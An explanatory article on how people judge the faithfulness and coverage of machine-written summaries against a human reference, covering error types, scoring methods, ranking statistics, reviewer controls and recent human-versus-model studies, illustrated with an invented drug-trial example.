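# Checking machine summaries against a human summary: how reviewers judge fidelity when the machine's version reads well

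## What does a reviewer look for when checking a summary?

People increasingly use language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text on request) to summarise research articles, news stories and medical reports. To check whether a model does this reliably, an organisation often asks a person to compare the model's summaries with one that a human wrote.

Checking a summary involves three texts. The source is the document being summarised. The reference summary is one that a person wrote and the organisation uses as its standard for comparison. The candidate summary is the one under review, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

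A reviewer checks two things, usually called faithfulness and coverage. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in the summary, and coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary keeps. A summary can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a one-line summary can be entirely faithful and cover almost nothing. To judge faithfulness, the reviewer takes a statement from the summary and looks for support in the source. Judging coverage means taking a point from the source and looking for it in the summary. The test procedure in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, works in both directions. It looks for most errors by going through the summary sentence by sentence, but it looks for a "missed turn" by going through the conversation.

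Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, whether or not it is accurate, and a reader can judge it from the summary alone. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) point out in *STORYSUMM* that faithfulness takes more work to judge, because a reviewer has to compare several sentences of summary with several paragraphs of source.

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for human reviewers of long summaries, counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Paraphrases and sound inferences are therefore acceptable. Subbiah and colleagues, who worked with short stories, also told their reviewers to ignore commentary, which they defined as sentences about a story's themes rather than its events.

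To judge coverage, a reviewer also needs the reference summary, because the source alone does not settle which of its contents are important. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) gives an unusually exact version of this comparison. Software extracts factual items, such as numbers and dates, from the source, the reference and the candidate summary. An omission is an item in the reference that the candidate lacks, and an invention is an item in the candidate that appears in neither the source nor the reference. These definitions are easy to apply, but anything the reference leaves out can never count as missing.

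### True, but not in the source

Faithfulness depends on whether the source supports a summary, not on whether the summary is true, so a summary can be faithful but false, or true but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both included the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the summary contradicts its source: if a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is an unfaithful summary of it, although it is true.

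Researchers do not use the terms "hallucination" and "factuality" consistently. "Hallucination" usually means content that the source does not support, but some authors use it for any false statement. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers measure "factuality" against world knowledge, while others measure it against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

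Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer should accept additions that are true but not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where they make a better summary, since human authors also draw on what they know. Such additions were common in their data, where all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the journalists' one-sentence summaries. (Those sentences were introductions to the articles, so the rate doesn't represent human summaries in general.) But if reviewers accept true additions, their verdicts depend on what they happen to know. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a golf article that mentions a player's six green jackets, and a summary that credits him with six wins in the Masters Tournament. A golf fan sees a paraphrase there, while other readers see an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues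 gave a separate label to statements that follow only from the source and outside knowledge together, and about 9% of the sentences in their collection received it.

For checking a model, the narrower standard of fidelity to the source is more practical, because two reviewers with the same document can settle a disagreement by pointing to it. But this standard doesn't catch errors in the source itself. Experts quoted in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) wanted summaries that did not carry forward "wrong information" from a mistaken source. A reviewer who notices that a summary has repeated a source's mistake should record separately that the summary matches the source and that the claim is false.

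### An invented example

The following case is made up. A report on a drug trial contains five facts:

1. Readmissions to hospital fell from 20% to 15% in patients under 65.
2. Older patients saw no difference.
3. Two of the nine hospitals stopped early over side effects.
4. The committee in charge wants a further trial before any decision on wider use.
5. The drug's maker paid for the trial.

A member of staff writes a reference summary, H. Three candidates, A, B and C, come from models.

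| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| H | Readmissions fell from 20% to 15% in patients under 65, but older patients saw no difference. Two of the nine hospitals stopped early over side effects. The committee wants a further trial before any decision on wider use. |
| A | Readmissions fell from 20% to 15% with the new drug, and the committee backed wider use after a further trial. |
| B | Under 65: readmissions 20%, then 15%. Older patients, no difference. Two hospitals of nine stopped early, side effects. Committee wants further trial before any decision, wider use. Maker paid for trial. |
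| C | Among patients under 65, readmissions fell from 20% to 15% with the new drug. The committee wants a further trial before any decision on wider use. |

Summary A reads best but contains two errors. It leaves out the age limit on the fall in readmissions, so the fall seems to apply to everybody. Its wording about the committee could mean either that the committee gave its backing after a further trial or that it has promised its backing once the trial is over, and the source supports neither reading. Summary B is unpleasant to read, but it includes all five facts and gets them right. Summary C is fluent and accurate, but a doctor who relied on it would not learn about the side effects.

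Summary B also shows why the reviewer needs the source at hand. Its sentence about who paid has no counterpart in H, so a reviewer who compared B with H alone could easily think it was made up.

### How meaning gets lost

Contradiction of the source is the plainest error a reviewer looks for. Ding and colleagues quote a boxing article in which José Aldo is about to make his eighth title defence, against Conor McGregor. In the model's summary, the eighth defence is McGregor's. The names and the number all come from the article, and only the connection between them is wrong. *InFi-Check* (2026), which catalogues errors of this sort, has an example where ten dead students and two dead teachers become two students and ten teachers.

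Invention, where a summary contains something the source lacks, seems to be more frequent than contradiction. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences and found about 15% unfaithful, mostly because of fabrications (12% of all sentences). The rate varied by model, from 3% of sentences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6% for GPT-5 to 32% for the small Qwen3-8B. Newer systems have since overtaken all of these. A model can invent analysis or a conclusion as well as a name. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) covers models that rewrote citizens' contributions to a public consultation in clearer form. In 100 rewrites that a human editor had needed to correct, 72% of the errors were analysis or conclusions absent from the citizen's text, and models added these even when the prompt forbade additions.

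A dropped condition is harder to spot, because every word that remains may come straight from the source. Summary A's first statement has this fault. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for it in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They coded three ways in which a result can become broader than its authors made it:

- a finding about particular participants turns into one about a whole category of people;
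- a past-tense result ("patients improved") moves into the present tense ("patients improve");
- a description turns into a recommendation.

For medical articles that also had expert-written summaries, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Summaries from three versions of Claude, however, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee used the source as their baseline and did not ask whether its own generalisations were justified, so they measured only faithfulness. The models date from early 2025 or before.

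A summary can repeat a source's claim but change how certain it sounds. "May cause" becomes "causes", or, in an example from *InFi-Check*, a film industry that "should still reach" nine billion dollars has "reached" it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They used a language model as a judge, after comparing it with 129 human annotators. They showed it an original sentence and a model's rewrite, without saying which was which, and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty. When five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers, between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original, though the task gave no obvious reason to change it. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paraphrase of a radiology report presented chronic lung disease as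 the explanation for what the scan showed, when the report had given it only as a possible explanation.

Belem and colleagues found the same tendency in summaries and rewrites of whole abstracts, where increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. They call this result initial because they had not validated the judge on long texts in the same way. The tendency has not clearly faded in newer models. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, put 40 open research questions to GPT-6 Astra, which correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied when asked directly but made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. These were answers to questions rather than summaries, but some overstated what related papers had established.

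A summary can shift the source's emphasis without containing a false sentence. Suppose a fourth candidate opened by saying that readmissions among younger patients had fallen by a quarter, spent two sentences on that, and mentioned the hospitals that stopped early only in a closing subordinate clause. Readmissions fell from 20% to 15%, which is a fall by a quarter but sounds smaller when described as five percentage points. A reviewer can catch shifted emphasis only by comparing the impression a reader would take from the summary with the impression the source gives.

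Omission, unlike the rest, is unavoidable because every summary has to leave something out. H omits the maker's payment, and whether that is a fault depends on the reader. A hospital manager may not care about the payment, but someone who has to weigh the evidence probably should. C's omissions are more serious because the details it leaves out, the older patients and the side effects, are all reasons for caution. Without them, the committee's wish for another trial looks routine.

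These kinds of error overlap, and reviewers won't always classify an error the same way. The statement about the committee in Summary A could count as a contradiction or as changed certainty, but the choice doesn't affect whether reviewers judge the summary faithful.

### The strict rule and agreement

Once a reviewer has judged each statement, those judgments have to be combined into a verdict on the whole summary. Under the strict rule, a summary counts as faithful only if the source supports every statement in it. Bao and colleagues apply a version of this rule by giving each summary the worst label that any part of it received. The alternative is an average. Krishna and colleagues, for example, score a summary by the share of its statements that the source supports. A summary with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement scores 90% on the average but fails under the strict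 rule.

Longer summaries are more likely to fail the strict rule. If 6% of a model's sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, a five-sentence summary has a 0.94⁵ chance of containing no errors, or about 73%, so roughly one summary in four fails. The rule also doesn't penalize omissions. Summary C passes with only two of the five facts. B and H also pass, and only A fails.

Agreement is how often different reviewers give the same verdict on the same summaries. The raw percentage can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, because some verdicts match by chance. If two reviewers each approved 90% of summaries at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for joint approvals, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint rejections). Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these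 reviewers actually agree on 90% of summaries, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. Alpha, a statistic based on the same idea, can handle larger groups of reviewers.

High agreement shows that reviewers apply a standard in the same way, but not that they are right, because people who skim the same passage or share the same assumption will make the same mistake. The reviewers in *STORYSUMM* reached a kappa of 0.85 and still missed errors that others found. Low agreement does not prove carelessness either, because sensible readers differ on some questions. Belem and colleagues' annotators, for example, reached an alpha of only about 0.25 on which of two texts sounded more certain. Bao and colleagues had their annotators work alone and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement was sometimes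 as low as zero in the first round and rose sharply in the second, which Bao and colleagues attributed to errors that even experienced people overlook. Some of the rise may have been persuasion, although the annotators were encouraged to hold their ground.

Ding and colleagues later rechecked some of these labels. One passage about the shortlist for the Booker Prize, a literary award, said the prize was in its 46th year. A model's summary referred to the 2014 shortlist. All the original annotators had marked that sentence as consistent with the passage, but a reader needs outside knowledge to get from the 46th year to 2014.

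## How are several machine summaries compared with a human one?

Reviewers can use a human summary as the standard for scoring machine summaries, or they can score it alongside them. In the drug-trial example, a reviewer who uses H as the standard checks how much of H's content appears in A, B and C. If the organisation mixes H in with the machine summaries instead, the reviewer gets four unlabelled summaries and judges them all against the trial report.

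When the human summary is the standard, no machine summary can beat it, because the score measures how closely each one resembles it. Any mistake in the human summary also becomes part of the standard. If reviewers instead rate the human summary alongside the machine ones without knowing which it is, a machine summary can be rated higher, but each reviewer has to decide what a good summary of the report should contain. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarising systems from 2017 to 2019 and found that only 25 had reviewers evaluate the reference summaries too.

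Which model ranks highest can depend on whether reviewers judge summaries against the article or against a human-written reference summary. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to rate summaries of 100 news articles. In separate tasks, the workers rated how well each summary covered the article's important content and how similar it was to the reference. Both ratings should reflect how well a summary selects what matters, but across twelve summarising systems their correlation was −0.25, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Twelve systems are too few to establish that the relationship is really negative, but a strong positive one would very likely have shown up. In a further comparison of four models, GPT-3, an early large language model, got the highest ratings when reviewers judged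 summaries against the article and the lowest when they judged them against the reference.

### The human summary as the standard

The quickest way to use H as the standard is to have a reviewer rate each candidate's similarity to it from 1 to 5. From a rating of 3, however, nobody can tell what is missing. Researchers therefore often break the reference into content units, which are small statements, each about the size of a clause, that a reviewer can check one at a time. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues call theirs atomic content units and use them as follows:

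1. A trained person writes out the facts in the reference. Each sentence gives one unit for its main point and further units for its other facts, with only as much context as a reader needs to understand them.
2. A reviewer takes one candidate and decides, for each unit, whether the candidate contains it. The only answers are yes and no.
3. The candidate's score is the number of units it contains divided by the total number of units.

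The same units are used for every later candidate, so they only have to be written once. It is still a lot of work. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues spent more than 150 hours building a collection this way for 2,500 documents, not counting the crowd workers' time.

H contains four facts, and here each fact is one unit. The reviewer looks for these four units in the candidates, and separately checks each candidate's statements against the report:

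| Candidate | H's facts covered | Statements the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

A mentions both the readmissions and the committee but gets no credit for coverage because it distorts both facts. B covers everything in H. Its fifth statement, about who paid for the trial, counts towards faithfulness but not coverage, because H doesn't include that fact.

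In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) define similar fractions for automatic evaluation, but they work equally well with human verdicts. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences that contain no error, and completeness (their word for coverage) is the share of key facts it conveys. They also define conciseness, the share of sentences that match at least one key fact. With H's facts as the key facts, B would score only 80% for conciseness, because its true statement about who paid would count as padding.

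A sentence can count towards completeness and still contain an error. In one worked example, only one of a summary's three sentences is correct, but two of them match key facts. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people apply these measures to 2,025 summaries. The reviewers had to check 101,013 pairs of key facts and summary sentences for matches.

Coverage scores also depend on how finely someone divides the reference. Suppose the writer of the units had split H's first fact into "readmissions fell from 20% to 15%" and "the fall was in patients under 65". A would then cover one unit in five, and C three in five instead of two in four. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write different units, but argue that this doesn't bias a comparison, because every summary is scored on the same ones. In this example the order stays the same, but the gaps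 between scores change, and A now gets some credit for a sentence that would mislead a doctor.

A plain count also treats every unit as equally important. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses several human summaries of the same source and weights each unit by how many of them contain it. Usually a few units appear in all the summaries and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

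Suppose H's author and three colleagues each summarise the trial report. All four mention the fall in readmissions among younger patients (weight 4), three mention the older patients (3), three mention the hospitals that stopped early (3), two mention the committee (2) and one mentions the maker's payment (1). C mentions the fall in readmissions and the committee, so its weights add up to 6. The original Pyramid score divides this by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. For two units that is 4 + 3 = 7, so C scores 6/7, or 86%. B has all five units and scores 100%, and this time it gets credit for the payment because one colleague included it.

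C's 86% seems high for a summary that omits the side effects. The formula measures whether C chose well for its size, but not whether that size was adequate. As a share of the full weight of 13, C would get 46%. The weights also reflect how often people mention a fact, so a warning that only one careful writer noticed gets the lowest weight. Four human summaries cost four times as much as one. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues used one reference per article and did not weight their units.

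Length matters for any score of this kind, because a longer candidate has more room for units and loses nothing by rambling. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues therefore also report a version with a penalty. If a candidate is L times as long as the reference, and L is greater than 1, they multiply its score by

e^((1 − L)/α)

where α is a positive number that sets how severe the penalty is. They chose α so that the scores no longer rose with length. The penalty can change the order of two systems. GSum, one of the twelve, covered 44.5% of the units with summaries of 78 words on average, and BRIO covered 44.0% with 70 words. After the penalty BRIO led by 37.2 to 34.9. Candidates no longer than the reference keep their full score, and that includes A, B and C.

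### The human summary among the candidates

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used the hidden design on a large scale. They compared human reference summaries of 1,820 items, including novels, scientific papers and European laws, with summaries by five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three people reviewed each item, and each saw the source and all six summaries at once, without names and in a separately randomized order. The reviewers did not know how many systems were involved, or that a person had written one of the summaries. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six from worst to best.

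Only 167 of 787 applicants passed the test to become one of these reviewers. Experts had already rated 20 items in each field, and applicants' ratings had to correlate with the experts' at 0.65 or more on every dimension. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from those of the other reviewers. Selection like this removes careless people but also some who disagree for good reasons, so the high agreement in the final data (an alpha of at least 0.70 on each dimension) partly reflects who was excluded.

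Reviewers can express their judgements in several ways, and the results depend on which one the organisation picks.

**Ratings by dimension** are the most informative, because they separate the reasons for a judgement. B could get 5 for faithfulness and 1 for fluency, and readers would know what was wrong with it. But one reviewer's 3 may be another's 4, and a reviewer's own ratings can change. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked some of their reviewers, without warning, to repeat their work a week later. On a five-point scale, the ratings had moved by an average of 0.92 points. Ratings also bunch together when the candidates are similar. On one set of news summaries, Tang and colleagues' reviewers gave many summaries a 4 or a 5, which made it hard to tell the models apart.

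A **full ranking** prevents bunching because the reviewer has to put one summary above another. Steen and Markert compared ranking with seven-point ratings on 100 news articles, each with four machine summaries and the human reference in random order. Reviewers agreed much more about coherence when they ranked the summaries (an alpha of 0.43) than when they rated them (0.22), but they agreed less about repetition (0.18 for ranking and 0.27 for ratings). Most of the summaries contained no repetition, and the reviewers weren't allowed ties, so they had to rank texts even when they saw no difference between them. The same could happen with faithfulness if most of the summaries contained no errors. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the summaries are in quality, or whether even the top one is good.

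In a **pairwise choice**, the reviewer sees two summaries and picks the better one. This is the easiest task, but the number of pairs grows quickly. For each source document, four summaries make six pairs and six summaries make fifteen. Tang and colleagues left pairwise choice out of their study because of the cost.

**Best-and-worst choice** is a compromise that takes less work. The reviewer sees a small set of summaries and names only the best and the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that with four items, these two answers determine the order of five of the six pairs. If a reviewer names H as the best and B as the worst, H must beat the other three, and A and C must both beat B. Only the order of A and C remains unknown. Unfortunately, this is the pair that matters for faithfulness, because C is accurate and A is not.

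Kiritchenko and Mohammad found best-and-worst choice more reliable than ratings for the same number of judgements, but they were studying the emotional strength of words and phrases. For the faithfulness of summaries, the advantage depends on the material. Tang and colleagues split their reviewers' judgements into two halves and checked whether both halves scored the four models alike. On the news summaries where ratings had bunched together, the correlation between the halves was 0.88 for best-and-worst choice and 0.46 for five-point ratings. On a second set, where the models differed more in quality, the figures were 0.90 and 0.93. Correlations across four models are rough, but the pattern matches Steen and Markert's caution about ties, so the choice of method should depend on the candidates being compared. An organisation that expects its models to be close could run a small pilot to see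 how the ratings spread.

### From rankings to win rates

Suppose three reviewers rank the summaries of the drug trial from best to worst:

- first reviewer: H, C, A, B
- second reviewer: C, H, A, B
- third reviewer: A, H, C, B

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one summary ranks above another. The first two reviewers place H above A and the third places A above H, so H's win rate against A is 2 out of 3. The other pairs work in the same way:

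| | against H | against C | against A | against B | all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 3/3 | 6/9 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 3/3 | 5/9 |
| B | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/9 |

B comes last every time, although it is the only summary with all five facts. It loses even to A, which contains no supported statement. The reviewers presumably disliked B's clipped phrases, but the win rates don't show why B lost, and they would be the same if B had been full of errors.

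Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues calculated their win rates from full rankings like these, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and then averaged over reviewers and documents. Asking reviewers to pick only the best and worst summaries would have preserved less information. In the example, H, C and A each come first once and B comes last three times, so a count of firsts and lasts would show a three-way tie above B, but the full rankings put H ahead of C and C ahead of A.

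The eighteen comparisons come from only three people and one document, so they are weaker evidence than eighteen independent judgements would be. Someone who dislikes clipped phrases, for example, will mark B down every time. Common significance tests treat each judgement as independent, and in Steen and Markert's simulations this raised the rate of false alarms (differences between systems that did not exist) by up to eight times. They also found that, for comparing systems on a fixed budget, collecting one judgement on each of many summaries is better than collecting several on the same few.

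### What a Bradley-Terry model adds

Win rates are hard to compare when summaries have faced different opponents. If C had met only B, and A had met only H, C would have a perfect record and A a poor one, but this would reveal little about how A and C compare. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, puts such results on a single scale. It assigns each summary a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of one summary beating another depends only on their two strengths:

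P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A summary with strength 2 should beat one with strength 1 in two comparisons out of three. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual results most likely. A win over a strong opponent raises a summary's strength more than a win over a weak one. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the analyst can set one of them to any convenient value.

With C fixed at 1, the three invented rankings give H a strength of about 1.60 and A about 0.63. The model then predicts that H would beat C 61% of the time and A 72% of the time, although H beat each of them in two of the three rankings. The predictions differ because the model places all the summaries on a single scale, and A is lower on it than C. B's strength is zero because B never won. Analysts usually avoid zero strengths by adding a small assumption that every summary has some chance of winning.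 Here every summary was compared with every other equally often, so the model puts them in the same order as a simple count of wins, but it becomes useful when reviewers have seen different pairs.

The resulting scale measures reviewers' preferences, whatever their reasons. If the three reviewers had cared only about accuracy and coverage, the same calculation would have put B first. A single scale also can't show a split among reviewers. If half ranked by readability and half by accuracy, A and B could both end up in the middle, even though each group had a clear favourite.

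Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what people's preferences depend on. One group of crowd workers gave overall scores to 900 texts, including news summaries, using whatever criteria they liked. A different group marked specific errors in the same texts. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered the overall scores, but by much less than a refusal to do the task. The other two of the three tasks were product descriptions and how-to guides, where readers may care less about a source, so faithfulness might affect the scores more for summaries alone.

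### Controls

In a **blind comparison**, reviewers are not told which summaries a machine wrote, so their opinions of machines, or of the colleague who wrote the human summary, don't affect their judgement. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also didn't tell reviewers that a human summary was included, so they had no reason to look for it. An experienced reader might still recognise the human summary by its style, since the human summaries in that study were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary than the models' summaries. An organisation can give all the summaries the same formatting and, at the end, ask reviewers to guess which one a person wrote. If they guess much better than chance, the comparison was not really blind.

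Showing the summaries in a new random order to each reviewer keeps any one summary from gaining by its position over the whole study, though position may still affect individual verdicts. A reviewer who always read the human summary first would meet the facts there and might judge the rest by it, while one who always read it last would be tired by then. In pairwise comparisons, half the reviewers can see each pair in reverse order.

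Reviewers also need the source at hand, except for questions the summary alone can answer, such as Steen and Markert's on coherence and repetition. But supplying the source doesn't guarantee that people use it. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had workers rate the same news summaries with and without the article. Across the twelve systems, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.93. They also looked at four individual reviewers, whose ratings with the article were closer to their own ratings without it (0.40) than to other people's ratings with it (0.19). The high correlation across systems may partly reflect that good summaries look good either way, but the individual reviewers' results are harder to explain unless personal taste had a large influence.

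Part of this was a preference for **length**. In the same data, the ratings that reviewers gave with the article in front of them had a correlation of 0.88 with the average length of a system's summaries, which ranged from 56 to 78 words. A model may therefore get higher ratings than another only because its summaries are longer. The Document Understanding Conferences, an early series of summarisation contests, removed this advantage by setting the same word limit for every writer, human or machine. The limit should suit the real task, though, because a model that is good at 50 words may not be good at 200. Where equal lengths aren't practical, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues recommend reporting length as a separate result.

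Scoring dimensions separately stops a pleasant style from making up for a lost fact, because a reviewer has to consider faithfulness in order to score it. But a reviewer's general impression of a text can still influence the separate scores. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Reviewers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither kind of error depends on the prompt, so the reviewers' dislike of the texts seems to have affected their judgment.

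Asking reviewers to check for errors can also affect their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from people who had checked for errors followed the errors more closely than scores from people who had not. An organisation that wants accuracy to count should therefore have reviewers check it before they rank the summaries, unless it wants to know what ordinary readers prefer, in which case it should ask people who have not seen the list of errors. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had the same reviewers check for errors and rank the summaries, so the rankings probably gave faithfulness more weight than casual readers would.

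**Attention checks** are items with known answers that the organisers plant among the real ones to find out whether reviewers are reading. Hosking and colleagues used the texts from other prompts as checks, and reviewers rated them below the genuine alternative more than 97% of the time. Lee and colleagues showed their reviewers an AI system's verdicts and replaced 20% of the tasks with checks to catch people who approved whatever the system had suggested. But a summary of the wrong article is easy to spot, and a reviewer who notices it may still miss a lost condition, so a check on faithfulness should resemble the errors that matter. In the drug-trial example, the organisers could delete "Among patients under 65" from C and count how many reviewers notice.

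## Is the human summary the better one?

An organisation learns little from comparing models with H unless H is good. H is accurate, but its author could have misread the trial report, run out of time or written for a different reader. Researchers have often compared human and machine summaries, with conflicting results. In a large comparison from 2026, reviewers ranked human summaries above machine summaries 66% to 90% of the time. In a recent hospital study, doctors preferred the machine summary for 95% of the stays they assessed.

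### The case that models had caught up

By 2023 some researchers thought that models already summarised as well as people. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people evaluate ten language models on two popular collections of news articles. They judged the reference summaries supplied with such collections too poor to be a fair standard, so they used new ones by freelance writers. The best model did about as well as the freelancers, and they attributed its performance mainly to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow written requests. They also found that individual reviewers differed widely, and suggested that evaluations based on single news articles might be reaching their limits.

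*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared human and machine summaries on five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of news articles, conversations and computer code, and summarizing in a different language from the source. Reviewers significantly preferred the models' summaries, which also did better on factual accuracy. Pu, Gao and Wan admitted that their title was a provocation and that the field still needed better reference summaries.

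In older collections, the "human summary" is sometimes a text that someone wrote for another purpose. The BBC sentences that Maynez and colleagues studied were introductions to articles, and most of them contained something the article did not support. Outperforming one of these sentences therefore doesn't show that a model summarises better than a person who is trying to summarise the article.

The freelancers were a fairer test, but they worked quickly. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), a freelance writer typically took about 15 minutes per summary. The paper cites a 2023 result in which people preferred models' summaries to freelancers' up to 84% of the time, though that was the models' best result, not the usual one. It uses large models' summaries as the references for testing small models, since a large model can produce hundreds in a few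 hours. This saves money, but if the model behind Summary A had written the reference for the drug trial, Summary C would lose marks for reporting the committee's position correctly.

### Different people, different summaries

Even a good human summary is only one of many that a competent person could have written. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over (2004) compared 20 pairs of 50-word summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences. Retired information analysts wrote the summaries, with two different people summarising the same set of about ten documents for each pair. On average, only 15% of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both summaries. If each summary contains 40 different words, that is about ten shared words, including words such as "the" and "of". Only six of the 20 pairs shared any three-word sequence.

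The analysts' summaries often differed in content as well as wording. For a set of documents on American military aircraft crashes, the first analyst wrote that crashes happen more often than people suspect and that only the serious ones attract much press coverage. The second listed crashes by year and type of aircraft, starting with four F-16s in 1988. Each summary would be sensible for some reader, but a candidate summary that matched one would get almost no credit when judged against the other.

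The two summaries with the most words in common described the Exxon Valdez oil spill. One gave its size as 8.4 million gallons and the other as 11.3 million. The source documents may have given different figures, but a reviewer who judged one summary against the other without checking the sources would mark the difference as an error.

Across two successive annual contests, the choice of human summary had a large effect on scores, about as large as the choice of judge. In the first, when the same judge scored the same 50-word candidates against two different human summaries, the two scores differed on average by 48% of the higher one. The next year, the organisers kept the human summary fixed and changed the judge, and the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores was again about 48%.

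Averages over many documents were steadier. Across 20 document sets, twelve systems' scores against one group of human summaries had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores against another group. In the 2003 contest, which used 30 sets and varied both the author and the judge, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. Harman and Over concluded that the ranking of systems was fairly stable on average, but that the scores for an individual set of documents were unreliable. An organisation that compares three models against a human summary of a single trial report therefore can't rely on the result. It would do better with thirty reports and several authors, even if each author wrote only a few summaries.

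### A comparison with 2026 models

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reopened the question in 2026 with much longer and more varied sources than the news articles of 2023. Their hidden human summaries came from five existing collections:

| Collection | Source | Human summary | Items people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | editors' synopses | 300 |
| SciNews | research papers | news articles for general readers | 300 |
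| DiverseSumm | groups of news articles on one event | combined summaries | 200 |
| VISTA | recorded conference talks | abstracts of the papers | 300 |
| EurLexSum | European laws in 24 languages | official summaries | 720 |

The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ran them between March and May 2026. Three crowd workers ranked the summaries of each item, giving 5,460 rankings in total.

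The human summaries had win rates of 0.66 to 0.90. On the five-point scales, they led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness (roughly, coverage) and faithfulness, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. For conciseness, only the difference from Gemini was statistically significant.

Win rates ignore the margin, so human summaries can lead by less than about half a point and still have win rates as high as 0.90 if that slight advantage recurs on most documents. At the lower end of the range, a win rate of 0.66, reviewers put the model's summary first about one time in three, so an organisation cannot assume that the human summary of any particular document is the best one available.

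The human summaries were shorter than the models', so length does not explain the human lead. The models also followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did.

Better prompts helped the models a little. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 items, where the human summaries won 71% of the time on informativeness and 68% on faithfulness. When each model first listed the source's most important claims and the evidence for them, those rates fell to 66% and 65%. When the models instead checked and revised a first draft, the rates were 69% and 64%. With a one-sentence prompt, they rose to 75% and 74%. An organisation that tests a model with a careless prompt will underrate it, but the human summaries still won most of the time with every prompt.

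Since the human summaries were already public, the models might have seen them in training and learned to imitate them. To test for this, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each collection. The workers had up to two hours per item and could consult reference works but not AI tools. The human summaries' lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five collections, and the researchers concluded that the main comparison had understated the human advantage.

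The growth was only 0.03 to 0.09 points, however, and it may have another explanation. The new authors worked from the same detailed instructions as the models, whereas the original authors had written their texts for other purposes, so the new summaries may have scored better simply because they fitted the task. Still, paid members of the public, with enough time and clear instructions, did at least as well against the models as editors and officials had.

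### How far to trust the raters

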